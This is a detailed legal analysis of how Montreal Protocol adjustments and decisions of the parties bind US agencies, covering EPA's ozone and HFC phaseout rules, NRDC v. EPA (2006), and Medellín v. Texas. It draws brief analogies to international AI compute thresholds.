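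Public comment still affected the rule, within the limits the adjustment set. EPA first proposed to allow only 15 percent in 1995, then raised the figure to 25 percent out of concern for owners of existing equipment, including more than 100 million vehicle air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. EPA explained that it could not go higher because the Protocol set the level. For methyl chloroform, a solvent, it chose a 1995 limit of 30 percent, stricter than the 50 percent the adjustment allowed.

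Congress never voted on this change, but the stakes were large. EPA estimated that the faster phaseout of CFCs and the other class I chemicals it covered, excluding methyl bromide, would cost $7 billion more than ending production in 2000. It estimated the extra benefits, mainly from preventing illness, at $48 billion to $189 billion. The range is wide partly because the estimates used different assumptions about the value of a life.

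The adjustment was only part of the reason for this. Before the parties met, an industry group had petitioned EPA to end most CFC production by 1996, and three environmental groups had asked for a deadline of the end of 1994. EPA based its rule on the science and on the availability of substitutes, and cited the adjustment as "additional authority".

### 2007: a steeper cut in HCFCs

By 2007 the Protocol already required industrialized countries to cut HCFCs by 65 percent in 2010. A scientific assessment published that March projected that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes would recover in 2049, five years later than previously estimated. The United States and other parties proposed faster schedules, and in September the parties agreed on one. UNEP's *Annex III* required industrialized countries to cut HCFCs by 75 percent from 2010 and by 90 percent from 2015. From 2020 they could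 make or consume only 0.5 percent of the baseline, for servicing existing equipment, and that allowance ends in 2030.

Section 605 of the Clean Air Act set no production limit before 2015 and would have let companies produce at their full baseline level from then until 2030. EPA had tightened that schedule in 1993, but it still needed another rule to meet the new target.

The Protocol sets a single cap for all HCFCs, weighted by ozone-depletion potential. The adjustment lowered the 2010 cap on US consumption from 5,334 weighted metric tons to 3,810, against a baseline of 15,240. EPA had to divide that total among particular chemicals and companies. It had been phasing out the most damaging HCFCs first. It gave each company allowances, each of which let the company produce or import one kilogram of a particular chemical.

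| Step | 1992 adjustment (CFCs) | 2007 adjustment (HCFCs) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties adopt it | 25 November 1992 | September 2007 |
| It enters into force | 22 September 1993 | 14 May 2008 |
| EPA proposes a rule | 18 March 1993 | 23 December 2008 |
| EPA publishes the final rule | 10 December 1993 | 15 December 2009 |
| First new limit applies | 1 January 1994 | 1 January 2010 |
| From adoption to final rule | 12½ months | about 27 months |
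| From adoption to first limit | about 13 months | about 27 months |

The longer lag in the second case is weak evidence of how fast EPA can work, because the parties had set the first limit more than two years ahead and the agency used the time. A better measure is the interval between proposal and final rule, which was just under nine months in 1993 and just under twelve months after EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2008), the proposal for the HCFC rule. That pace is tolerable for a chemical being phased out over decades. But if an international body lowered an AI compute threshold every six months, an agency working at this pace would still be writing one figure into a rule when the body set the next.

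A late rule would also have had different consequences in the two cases. In 1993, the looser limit in the statute would have applied. By 2009, EPA's regulations allowed companies to produce or import the two main HCFCs only if they held allowances for that year, and EPA had issued none for 2010 or later. If the agency had missed the deadline, production and imports of both would have had to stop. EPA could therefore describe its rule as relieving a restriction, even though the rule carried out a 75 percent cut. The arrangement protected the treaty limit from delay and gave companies a strong reason to want the rule on time.

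Companies challenged the 2009 rule in court and in 2010 won a ruling that struck down part of it. In its proposed replacement, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, EPA read the ruling as applying to the individual baselines and allowances. The dispute was about how EPA had divided the national total, and the 75 percent cut stayed in place. EPA issued the final replacement, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2013), in April 2013, more than three years after the limit had begun.

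In 2009, EPA found that all three conditions in section 606(a) were met, so it again did not need to rely on the adjustment alone. The US government had supported the Copenhagen schedule and had proposed a faster one in 2007, so neither case shows what would happen if the parties adopted an adjustment that an administration opposed. Section 606(a)(3) would still require a rule, but someone might have to petition and then sue to get it.

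### 1998: Congress fixes the date for methyl bromide

EPA listed methyl bromide as a class I chemical in December 1993. The Clean Air Act required production of a newly listed class I chemical to end within seven years of the following 1 January, which meant by 1 January 2001. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted an adjustment that gave industrialized countries until 2005 and developing countries until 2015. American growers therefore stood to lose the chemical four years before their competitors in other industrialized countries.

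On 21 October 1998, Congress added section 604(h) to the Clean Air Act through a large spending act. The section barred EPA from ending production before 1 January 2005 and required it to follow a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than," the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". That schedule included the 1997 adjustment, which had entered into force on 5 June 1998, according to the University of Oregon.

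EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1999) put the first step into effect, cutting production and consumption by 25 percent for 1999. EPA published the rule on 1 June, five months into the year it covered. EPA's *Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* lists the later cuts as 50 percent in 2001, 70 percent in 2003 and 100 percent in 2005. The 1998 act also allowed exemptions for critical uses, which led to the 2006 court case.

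For most chemicals, the Protocol sets the minimum restrictions that American law must impose. For methyl bromide, Congress also made the Protocol's 1998 schedule the strictest that EPA could impose. If the parties had later moved the end of production from 2005 to 2003, the United States would have had a treaty obligation to meet the earlier date, but section 604(h) would have barred EPA from imposing it.

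Congress made section 604(h) apply "notwithstanding" two other subsections of section 604, but did not mention sections 606 or 614. An environmental group could have argued that section 604(h) is itself a provision of the ozone title, so a stricter adjustment would prevail over it under section 614(b). A court would probably have rejected this argument because it would make the date in section 604(h) pointless, and because judges usually prefer a later, more specific provision to an older, general one. The question never became urgent because the parties did not change the main schedule for industrialized countries.

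### HFCs: percentages in the statute

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many older refrigerants. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Protocol. It entered into force in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it. The US Senate approved the amendment in September 2022, and the United States ratified it the following month.

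By then Congress had already passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (AIM Act), in December 2020. The Act limits HFCs to 90 percent of a baseline through 2023, 60 percent from 2024, 30 percent from 2029, 20 percent from 2034 and 15 percent from 2036. These are Kigali's steps for most industrialized countries, and Congress also copied details of Kigali's baseline. That baseline includes 15 percent of a country's HCFC baseline, which in turn includes 2.8 percent of its 1989 CFC use. The AIM Act's formula includes the product of those two percentages, 0.42 percent of 1989 CFC levels.

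American companies needed allowances to produce or import HFCs starting in January 2022, a year before the Kigali Amendment bound the United States. This requirement came entirely from the AIM Act. One importer later challenged the Act, arguing that it gave EPA too much freedom in dividing the allowances.

Now that the United States is a party to Kigali, the other parties can tighten its HFC limits by adjustment. If they lowered the 2034 limit from 20 percent to 10, the United States would be bound internationally by the lower limit, but the AIM Act would still allow 20 percent. The Act has no counterpart to section 606(a)(3), and EPA may speed up the schedule only in response to a petition, after considering matters such as the availability of substitutes. Section 614(b) probably would not help, because it resolves conflicts with the Clean Air Act's ozone title, and Congress enacted the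 AIM Act as a separate law. Unless EPA granted a petition, Congress would have to pass a new statute to hold American companies to 10 percent.

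## Why a US court refused to enforce decisions of the Montreal parties

The parties to the Montreal Protocol do much of their business through decisions, which don't adjust the controls on a chemical or amend the treaty's text. In August 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not have to obey two of these decisions, even though the Clean Air Act told the agency to stay consistent with the Protocol. The judges believed no court had faced the question before. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had brought the case, which is known as *NRDC v. EPA* (Randolph and Edwards, 2006).

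### The exemption and its conditions

The Protocol's 2005 ban on methyl bromide in industrialized countries has one main exception. Under Article 2H(5), the ban does not apply "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" the amount necessary for uses "agreed by them to be critical uses". Congress wrote a matching exception into section 604(d)(6) of the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

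In 1997 the parties had adopted a decision setting criteria for these exemptions. A use was critical only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible substitute existed. Even then, a country was to allow new production only after taking all feasible steps to minimize the use, and only if existing stocks could not supply enough gas of adequate quality.

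EPA invited applications for 2005 exemptions in May 2002, and its biologists and economists reviewed them. In February 2003 the United States asked the parties for about 10,000 metric tons across sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November and called an extra meeting for March 2004, where they agreed on 8,942 tons. Up to 7,659 tons could be new production and consumption, and the other 1,283 had to come from stocks. The parties also agreed that each country "should ensure" that it applied the 1997 criteria and that its procedures "take into account available stocks".

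EPA's December 2004 rule allowed the full 7,659 tons without subtracting any stocks. It also let users with no critical need draw on the stocks. EPA would not disclose how much methyl bromide companies held, but the evidence suggested they held at least as much as the whole critical-use allowance for 2005. If EPA had subtracted all of it, American users might have needed no new production that year.

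NRDC objected to both choices and complained that EPA had approved 8,942 tons of use without checking whether users could manage with less. EPA answered that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the rest of the decisions was "hortatory", meaning it urged governments to act but did not oblige them to.

### NRDC's right to sue

NRDC first had to show that the rule harmed its members. In March 2006 the same three judges dismissed the case because they thought the yearly risk to those members was trivial. They did not decide the legal status of the parties' decisions. ELR's summary of that first ruling, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), says this question raised "novel and difficult issues".

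The judges changed their minds after EPA's own expert explained that lifetime risk was the better measure. EPA estimated that the rule gave each person about a 1 in 129,000 chance of developing nonfatal skin cancer over a lifetime, while the industry's estimate was about 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule. They withdrew their first opinion and ruled on NRDC's claims.

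### The court's reasoning

NRDC argued that the Clean Air Act required EPA to follow the Protocol and that Article 2H(5) of the Protocol let the parties agree on the scope of the exemption, so the parties' agreements limited what EPA could do. Both sides accepted that the two decisions were not adjustments. This weakened NRDC's case because the Act's definition of the Protocol includes adjustments but does not mention other decisions. NRDC therefore had to rely on Article 2H(5) to show that the decisions bound EPA.

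Judge Randolph, writing for the court, reasoned that if courts could enforce the decisions like statutes, then Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed the parties to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's approval. He did not decide whether the Constitution allowed either. Judges try to read statutes in ways that avoid serious constitutional doubts, and he found it "far more plausible" that the Act and the Protocol had created "an ongoing international political commitment". Governments enforce such a commitment by negotiating with each other, and courts have no role.

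He illustrated the point with a hypothetical treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agree to conserve fossil fuel but do not specify how. Representatives of the three countries later meet and agree to lower the speed limit on all major highways to 45 miles an hour. "No one would say that United States law has thus been made," he wrote.

EPA had described the decisions as agreements about how to interpret and apply the exemption. Courts consult such agreements when a treaty's wording is unclear. Randolph replied that the details of the exemption "are not ambiguous. They are nonexistent." The Protocol set no conditions for the exemption, so in his view the parties had filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting its words.

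He also called Article 2H(5) an "agreement to agree". Courts usually refuse to enforce a contract in which the two sides only promise to settle the terms later. If they later agree on terms, that agreement is enforceable only if it is itself a contract. By analogy, the decisions would have had to be treaties to be enforceable, and they plainly were not.

Finally, Randolph considered how the parties had behaved. When they met again in 2005 to settle the exemptions for 2006, well after EPA's rule had taken effect, they neither criticized the United States nor began the Protocol's noncompliance procedure. He inferred that they intended to enforce their decisions only through negotiation.

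The court therefore never decided whether EPA had met the conditions. It upheld the rule "even if inconsistent with those agreements".

### Judge Edwards and the Nicaragua case

Randolph called an earlier D.C. Circuit case, *Committee of United States Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan* (1988), "highly suggestive" of the answer. The plaintiffs in that case tried to stop American funding for the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice had ruled in 1986 that this support violated international law, but the President asked for more money and Congress approved it. The plaintiffs lost. Randolph took the case to mean that American judges cannot use the international court's rulings as a legal standard for reviewing agency actions. He conceded that the Montreal decisions might be different, because Congress had told EPA to abide by the Protocol and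 because the decisions set rules for carrying out a continuing commitment.

Judge Edwards agreed that NRDC should lose but thought the 1988 case was irrelevant. He wrote that the plaintiffs in that case lost because the statute funding the Contras prevailed over the earlier treaty they relied on. In NRDC's case, nobody suggested that Congress had overridden the Montreal Protocol.

Each judge was partly right about the 1988 case. *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power* (Cotter 2008), a critique of the ruling, quotes the 1988 opinion's statement that the international court's judgments "resist importation into American law as substantive legal standards". That is close to what Randolph said. But the statement is based on a clause in the international court's statute that limits each judgment to the states and the dispute before it. The Montreal Protocol has no such clause for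 its parties' decisions, so the 1988 case is weak support for Randolph, even though it goes further than Edwards acknowledged.

Edwards called the court's holding "precise and limited". He read it as resting on two non-constitutional grounds: nothing in the Protocol suggested that the decisions bound domestic courts, and the decisions did not clarify an ambiguous term.

He contrasted them with the later agreement in *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), a case about a terrorist attack on passengers waiting to board a flight. A treaty made airlines liable for injuries during "embarking", and the judges held that this covered people still in the terminal. They relied partly on the later agreement, which the major airlines had made in 1966, because it showed that the treaty's purpose was to protect passengers. Edwards also left open whether American courts must follow the judgments of an international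 court, a question the Supreme Court took up two years later in *Medellín v. Texas*.

### Was NRDC only asking the court to apply a statute?

Critics say that NRDC did not need the decisions themselves to be law. Cotter argued that Congress had ordered EPA to stay consistent with the Protocol, so a court that struck down the rule would only have been enforcing the statute against the agency. He also pointed out that the treaty in the speed-limit example contains no ban and does not mention speed.

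With those features added, the treaty in the example bans driving above 45 miles an hour except on roads the parties agree to exempt, and Congress lets the Transportation Department exempt roads "to the extent consistent with" the treaty. The parties exempt 100 American roads on condition that trucks stay below 45. If the department then exempts all 100 roads for every vehicle, it is no longer obvious that the department has obeyed Congress.

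Cotter weakens his case in two places. He quotes the Protocol's statement that decisions "shall be binding on all Parties", but that clause is about adjustments. He also writes that the court agreed EPA had violated the conditions, but the court only assumed this for the sake of argument.

The court's defenders can reply that Congress left decisions out of its definition of the Protocol. Section 604(d)(6) requires consistency with the Protocol as Congress defined it, and under Article 2H(5) only the amount the parties have permitted matters. EPA authorized exactly that amount. The government argued that the parties could only grant or refuse permission, while NRDC argued that they could attach conditions. The case note *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2007) points out that the court did not decide this question. If it had accepted the government's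 answer, it could have ruled for EPA without discussing the Constitution.

*Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives another reason for caution, which is that an international body, unlike an American agency, is not bound by American law or responsive to American voters. A judge who doubts that Congress meant to give such a body power over an agency can reasonably ask for clearer words than "consistent with".

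This reply is more convincing for the 2004 decision than for the 1997 criteria, because Congress enacted section 604(d)(6) in October 1998, thirteen months after the parties adopted the criteria. A court could have read the section as accepting rules that Congress had already been able to see, in which case nobody abroad would have been making new American law. Neither opinion discusses this reading. One argument against it is that Congress could have named the criteria in the statute but didn't.

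### Political, binding or enforceable

Duncan Hollis, who had been a lawyer for the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, objected in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* that the court had considered only whether the decisions were political or enforceable in American courts. It had overlooked the possibility that they bound the United States only internationally, as he thought rulings by the World Trade Organization's appeals body did. He had never heard anyone suggest that the parties' decisions had no legal force. He added that the parties might have been silent about EPA's rule because they thought EPA had complied.

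In a comment on that post, John Knox explained why this middle position was awkward for the court. If the decisions bound the United States under the Protocol, an exemption that violated them would hardly be "consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the Clean Air Act might then make them enforceable. The court avoided this result by calling the decisions political, but it had little evidence for that label beyond the parties' silence. Other governments are also free to reject an American court's view of what the United States owes them.

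Hollis feared that the ruling would let EPA ignore the tonnage limits as well as the conditions. If EPA had allowed 20,000 tons of new production, the court's statement that inconsistency with the decisions does not violate domestic law would seem to cover that too. But Article 2H(5) bans whatever the parties have not permitted, so a court could strike down the excess by applying the treaty's own ban. Hollis thought EPA's argument implied something similar, because the agency had called the guidelines politically binding without saying the same of the quotas. The court did not need to settle the question because EPA had stayed within the tonnage limits.

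An ordinary lease shows how this could work and casts doubt on the "agreement to agree" argument. If a lease bars subletting except as the landlord permits, and the landlord permits it for one summer, a tenant who sublets for a year breaks the lease, even though the permission was not a contract. The parties had also reached their agreement nine months before EPA issued its rule, so nothing was left to agree on.

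### Interpreting a term or filling a gap

Both opinions rely on the distinction between interpreting a treaty and filling a gap in it, but the distinction is harder to apply than the judges suggest. Article 2H(5) covers production "necessary" for "critical uses". The judges' first opinion, which Go Syfert's *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA, 464 F.3d 1 (D.C. Cir. 2006)* reprints, states that the 1997 decision "defines critical uses". One could also argue that new production is not "necessary" while enough gas is in storage. On that reading, the condition about stocks interprets a word in the treaty.

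The court could answer that the Protocol lets the parties decide which uses are critical and how much new production is necessary. On this reading, a use is critical if the parties agree that it is, and the necessary amount of new production was the 7,659 tons they agreed on. "Critical" and "necessary" would then have no independent meaning that a decision could explain.

That is a fair reading of an unusual clause, but many treaty terms have a meaning even without a later decision by the parties. If a treaty restricted "large" factories and the parties later decided that "large" meant more than 500 workers, a judge following either opinion could use the decision as evidence of what the treaty means, but might find other evidence more convincing.

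### Adjustments and the constitutional question

The ruling does not settle whether a court would enforce an adjustment, which the Clean Air Act mentions and the Protocol makes binding. Knox asked how the D.C. Circuit would handle a claim that EPA had failed to carry out an adjustment. The judges could hardly call it a political commitment, so they might have to face the constitutional question they had avoided. In this case, the judges treated Article 2H(5) as part of the Protocol without hesitation, although the parties had added its current text through an adjustment in 1997, without a Senate vote. This is only weak evidence of how they would rule, because Congress had accepted that phaseout schedule by statute in 1998.

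Commentators disagreed about how much the court had said on the Constitution. Julian Ku, a law professor whose article the court cited, wrote on Opinio Juris that it had rejected "what it suggested would be an impermissible delegation". The Volokh Conspiracy noted that the court had not directly held that Congress cannot delegate abroad. The 2007 case note called the constitutional remarks dicta, comments that were not needed for the result and so do not bind later courts. The judges' constitutional doubts influenced how they read the statute, but another court could resolve those doubts differently.

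### Later cases, to 2026

NRDC asked for another rehearing in November 2006, and the D.C. Circuit refused. The group also challenged the 2007 exemption, for which EPA had reused its 2004 framework, according to WIMS's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. EPA* (2008). FindLaw's *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2008) records the court's January 2008 ruling that the earlier judgment barred this challenge. A party usually cannot reargue an issue it has already lost. By then, EPA had issued its 2008 exemption, which again covered new production, imports and supplies from stocks.

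Courts have since cited the 2006 ruling mainly for its holding on the right to sue, that a small increase in the risk of illness can be enough to bring a lawsuit. An opinion in the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) cited it for this, as did the D.C. Circuit in *Sierra Club v. DOT* (2025). Go Syfert's automated list of citing cases, which runs to 2026 and contains some false matches, shows no court applying the holding on treaty decisions to another treaty.

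Trial courts have applied a treaty body's rules where Congress clearly referred to them. In *State of Alaska et al. v. Kerry et al* (2013), Alaska challenged low-sulfur fuel requirements for ships, which came from a 2010 amendment to an annex of MARPOL. The American statute makes it unlawful to violate MARPOL and defines the treaty to include amendments in force for the United States. The federal court in Alaska held that the amendment was enforceable without a new vote in Congress. The Secretary of State could have refused the amendment, so the court rejected the argument that Congress had handed its power to the International Maritime Organization.

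*Southern Cross Seafoods, LLC v. United States* (2025) is closer to NRDC's case. A statute bars imports of Antarctic marine life caught in violation of a "conservation measure" adopted by an international commission. Russia blocked the commission from setting a 2021–22 catch limit for Patagonian toothfish, sold in the United States as Chilean sea bass. The National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that without a limit, nobody could legally fish for toothfish in the area, and refused to let an importer bring in fish caught there.

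The federal trial court in southern Florida used the commission's measure as the legal standard for judging the agency and found that the agency had read the measure correctly. It did not mention *NRDC v. EPA*. The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference between the two rulings. The fishing statute refers to the commission's measures by name, but section 604(d)(6) refers only to the Protocol. If Congress had written "consistent with the Montreal Protocol and the decisions of its parties", the D.C. Circuit would have found it much harder to avoid the constitutional question.

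The government won all three cases, and the Florida court gave great weight to the government's reading of the fishing treaty. In the later Alaska and Florida cases, the agencies wanted to apply the international rule. NRDC had tried to use a treaty body's decision to force an unwilling agency to be stricter, and neither later case shows that such a claim can succeed.

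## When a treaty itself makes an international decision enforceable: Medellín v. Texas

The lawsuits over methyl bromide, ship fuel and toothfish all depended on statutes in which Congress had referred to a treaty or to a treaty body's measures. If Congress has passed no such statute, an international decision can take effect in U.S. law only through the treaty behind it. The leading case on when a treaty can do this is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín asked the Texas courts to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three.

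### The arrest, the judgment and the memorandum

Medellín was a Mexican national who had lived in the United States since preschool. Houston police arrested him early on 29 June 1993 for the rape and murder of two teenage girls, and he signed a confession within about three hours. The police did not tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, as required by the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States had ratified in 1969. Garcia explains that a consulate can arrange a lawyer and help a prisoner find evidence or witnesses. A jury convicted Medellín, and he was sentenced to death. He first raised the treaty after his appeal had failed, and the Texas courts held that he was too late. They also found he had not shown that the police's failure affected his conviction or sentence.

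Mexico took the United States to the ICJ. Both countries had accepted a separate Optional Protocol that gave the court authority over disputes about the consular convention. The court's judgment in *Avena*, issued on 31 March 2004, covered Medellín and 50 other prisoners and required the United States to review their cases "by means of its own choosing".

On 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush told his Attorney General in a memorandum that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later the United States withdrew from the Optional Protocol. The withdrawal kept new disputes of this kind out of the ICJ but did not undo *Avena*. Medellín applied to the Texas courts again, relying on the judgment and the memorandum. The state's highest criminal court dismissed his application because it thought neither was binding federal law.

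By then Medellín also could not rely on the consular convention alone. In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), which involved foreigners not named in *Avena*, the Supreme Court disagreed with the ICJ and held that states could apply their ordinary deadlines to claims under the convention. Medellín therefore had to show that the ICJ's judgment itself bound Texas.

### A test from 1829

The rule that only some treaties are self-executing comes from *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land in territory that Spain had given up. The United States had agreed in an 1819 treaty that earlier Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that an American court must treat a treaty like a statute when it "operates of itself", but that a promise to do something later is a matter for the political branches. He read the land-grant clause as a promise that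 Congress would confirm the grants. Congress had not done so, and the claimants lost.

Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Court looked at the equally authentic Spanish text. In Spanish, the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed", which suggested that the treaty itself had confirmed them. The Court changed its mind and treated the same clause as self-executing.

*Ware v. Hylton* (1796) shows that a treaty could pass this test without mentioning domestic courts. The 1783 peace treaty with Britain promised that creditors would meet "no lawful impediment" in recovering their debts. A Virginia statute had let debtors pay what they owed British creditors into a state fund instead. The Court enforced the treaty over the statute, although Congress had passed no law to implement the treaty. Neither country gave treaties direct domestic force when they signed this one, but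 the Constitution's Supremacy Clause later did so in the United States.

For most of the next two centuries, the Supreme Court usually decided whether to enforce a treaty without discussing the test, so lower courts had to work it out for themselves. In the 1970s and 1980s, some of them weighed as many as six factors, including the treaty's purposes, the other ways of enforcing it and judges' ability to resolve the dispute (Bradley 2009, *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*). According to *Treaties as Law of the Land* (Vázquez 2008), *Medellín* was the first case in which the Supreme Court denied relief solely because a treaty was not self-executing.

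### The majority: three treaties and no domestic force

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by four other justices. Nobody disputed that the ICJ's decision created an international obligation, so he examined whether the Optional Protocol, the United Nations Charter or the ICJ's Statute, which is annexed to the Charter, made the decision enforceable in domestic law.

Chief Justice Roberts read the Optional Protocol as giving the ICJ only the authority to hear disputes. A state can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to obey its decision. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, the parties had to submit some disputes to a panel, but they then agreed on a resolution themselves, normally following the panel's recommendations.

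The duty to obey the ICJ comes from Article 94 of the Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with judgments in its own cases. Roberts agreed with the executive branch that these words are a promise of future action by a country's political branches, noting that the drafters had not written "shall" or "must". He gave more attention to the remedy in the same article, which lets the winning state go to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. He reasoned that the President and the Senate had counted on the American veto in the Council when the United States joined the UN. If judges had to enforce ICJ judgments automatically, "there would be nothing to veto", and the political branches would lose the option of not complying.

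The ICJ's Statute makes each judgment binding only on the states that were parties to the case. This also counted against Medellín, because an individual cannot be a party to an ICJ case.

Roberts also noted that neither Medellín nor his supporters had identified any country, among the consular convention's 171 parties, whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding. He warned that if such judgments became federal law, they might override Acts of Congress as well as Texas procedure, because a later self-executing treaty prevails over an earlier statute. He did not work out whether the treaty's date or the judgment's would be compared with the statute's.

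Under the ruling, a differently worded treaty could make an international judgment enforceable in domestic law. Roberts accepted that an agreement to give such a judgment domestic effect "can be a treaty obligation like any other", provided it is consistent with the Constitution. He wrote that the treaty's terms must reflect a decision by the President and the Senate that it should have domestic effect, but that it needs no "talismanic words".

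### Why the President could not fill the gap

The Bush administration agreed with Texas that the judgment had no domestic legal force by itself. But it argued that the President could give the judgment that force, because a treaty that obliges the country to comply must implicitly authorize him to ensure compliance.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. A President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Roberts put Bush's memorandum in the weakest category. The Senate approves a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that it will have no domestic effect without a statute, so a President who gives it that effect on his own acts against that understanding. Both a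 self-executing treaty and a statute need votes in Congress, and Congress had not voted on the memorandum.

The administration also cited the President's long-standing power to settle financial claims between Americans and foreign governments. The majority limited that power to such settlements and noted that no earlier President had ordered state courts to reopen criminal convictions.

A President may still comply by other lawful means. After the ICJ drew a sea boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine in 1984, a federal agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, issued a rule that followed it. But after a 2001 judgment about German prisoners, the State Department could only send letters encouraging state governments to consider the consular convention when deciding on clemency. Likewise, the President can have an agency adopt a treaty body's limit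 on industry if Congress has already given that agency power to regulate the subject, but can otherwise only ask for compliance.

### Justice Stevens: a close case that Texas should have settled

Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but thought the case was closer than Roberts did. He saw no presumption against self-execution, and he placed Article 94's promise to comply with judgments between two clearer kinds of clause. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not ratified, decisions of a seabed disputes chamber "shall be enforceable" like judgments of a country's highest court. In a 1951 treaty on plant diseases, by contrast, the parties "undertake to adopt the legislative, technical and administrative measures" it specifies.

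Because the wording was ambiguous, Stevens weighed the risk of a mistake and preferred to let the political branches decide whether to enforce an ICJ judgment. Some judgments concern matters such as military action, and judges would have to carry out those too if every judgment were enforceable. He also suggested that Congress could make ICJ judgments enforceable after a waiting period, during which it could step in. Congress already used a 120-day wait for international fishery agreements.

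Justice Stevens's opinion also urged Texas to grant Medellín a hearing, which the state could do without a federal order. Texas had caused the breach by not telling Medellín about his rights, and a hearing would have been a small burden. Oklahoma had faced the same judgment in 2004. Its courts ordered a hearing for Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51 prisoners, and its governor commuted his death sentence the same day.

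### Justice Breyer: the text cannot answer the question

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, argued that the majority was wrong to look for language about domestic force in the treaty's text, because the absence of such language "proves nothing at all". Negotiators from many countries write treaties, and each country has its own rules on giving them domestic force. Britain nearly always needs a statute, while the Netherlands can apply many treaties directly. Drafters therefore have no reason to settle what American courts should do, and would struggle to agree if they tried.

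Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, and he found that none of the provisions had explicit wording on the point. In *Comegys v. Vasse* (1828), which closely resembled Medellín's case, the Court treated an international tribunal's award as final under a treaty in which the United States had agreed to "undertake to make satisfaction" of certain claims. The Medellín majority replied only that *Comegys* involved a different treaty. Breyer also noted that the Spanish text of Article 94, which is equally authentic, uses "compromete a cumplir". He read this as a present commitment to perform, without the tentativeness the majority found in "undertakes".

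Justice Breyer proposed replacing the majority's approach with practical questions: whether the provision deals with matters that judges usually handle, whether it is specific enough for them to apply, and whether enforcing it would require a new kind of lawsuit or cause a conflict with another branch. The answers all favored Medellín. His claim concerned an individual's rights in a criminal case, and the ICJ had ordered a hearing of a kind that courts hold every day. The President wanted the ICJ's decision enforced, and Congress had not objected.

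Breyer illustrated the effect of a judgment with a contract for the sale of "grain". If the two sides agree to let an arbitrator decide whether grain includes rye, and the arbitrator decides that it does, they will read the contract as though it said so. Breyer thought the consular convention was itself self-executing, and that it made no sense for a promise to accept the ICJ's reading of it to have no force until Congress acted. About 70 other American treaties had similar terms for sending disputes to the ICJ, and many of those treaties concerned property and trade.

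Breyer's account of the earlier cases is hard to answer, and Roberts mostly left it unanswered. He objected instead that under Breyer's questions, senators could not know what they were voting for, because a judge would decide years later whether a particular judgment counted as law. That objection has force for a body that sets industrial limits. A cap of 80 tonnes a day is specific enough for any judge to apply, which favors enforcement under Breyer's approach. But the cap is a regulatory figure and not a traditional private right, which counts against enforcement, so negotiators could not tell in advance how a court would rule.

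### What happened to Medellín

Medellín asked the Court to delay his execution so that Congress could pass a statute. The Court refused on 5 August 2008, and Texas executed him the same day. The Court observed that Congress had only introduced a bill in the four years since *Avena*. Breyer answered that until March of that year, members of Congress could reasonably have thought no bill was necessary.

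In January 2009 the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated international law by allowing the execution. John Bellinger, who had argued the case for the United States, told lawmakers in *An international treaty Congress should support* (Bellinger, 2011) that other countries could not be expected to honor their treaty obligations to Americans if the United States ignored its own. In July 2011 the Supreme Court voted five to four against delaying the execution of Humberto Leal García, another of the 51, although the Obama administration had asked for time and a senator had just introduced a bill, which did not pass, to give him a hearing.

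### Is the treaty self-executing, or the decision made under it?

*Medellín* is easy to misread because it concerns both a treaty and a decision that an international body made later. The majority warned against confusing a treaty with a judgment that a tribunal issues under it. Roberts wrote that a treaty may be enforceable in American courts even if the ICJ's judgments about it are not.

Suppose a self-executing treaty provides that no factory may produce more than 100 tonnes of a chemical a day, and that the parties "undertake to comply" with any lower cap its council adopts. The council lowers the cap to 80. An American court could order a factory producing 120 tonnes to cut back to 100, because the treaty itself sets that limit. The lower cap also binds the United States, but after *Medellín* the court would probably not order the factory to cut back to 80, because the promise to comply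 with the council's cap has the same wording as Article 94.

Conversely, Vázquez points out that a treaty could require domestic courts to enforce every future decision of a tribunal while still needing a statute to take effect. Congress would then have to act once, and later decisions would apply without further votes. For a body that changes its rules often, this might work better than a self-executing treaty that leaves the status of later changes unclear.

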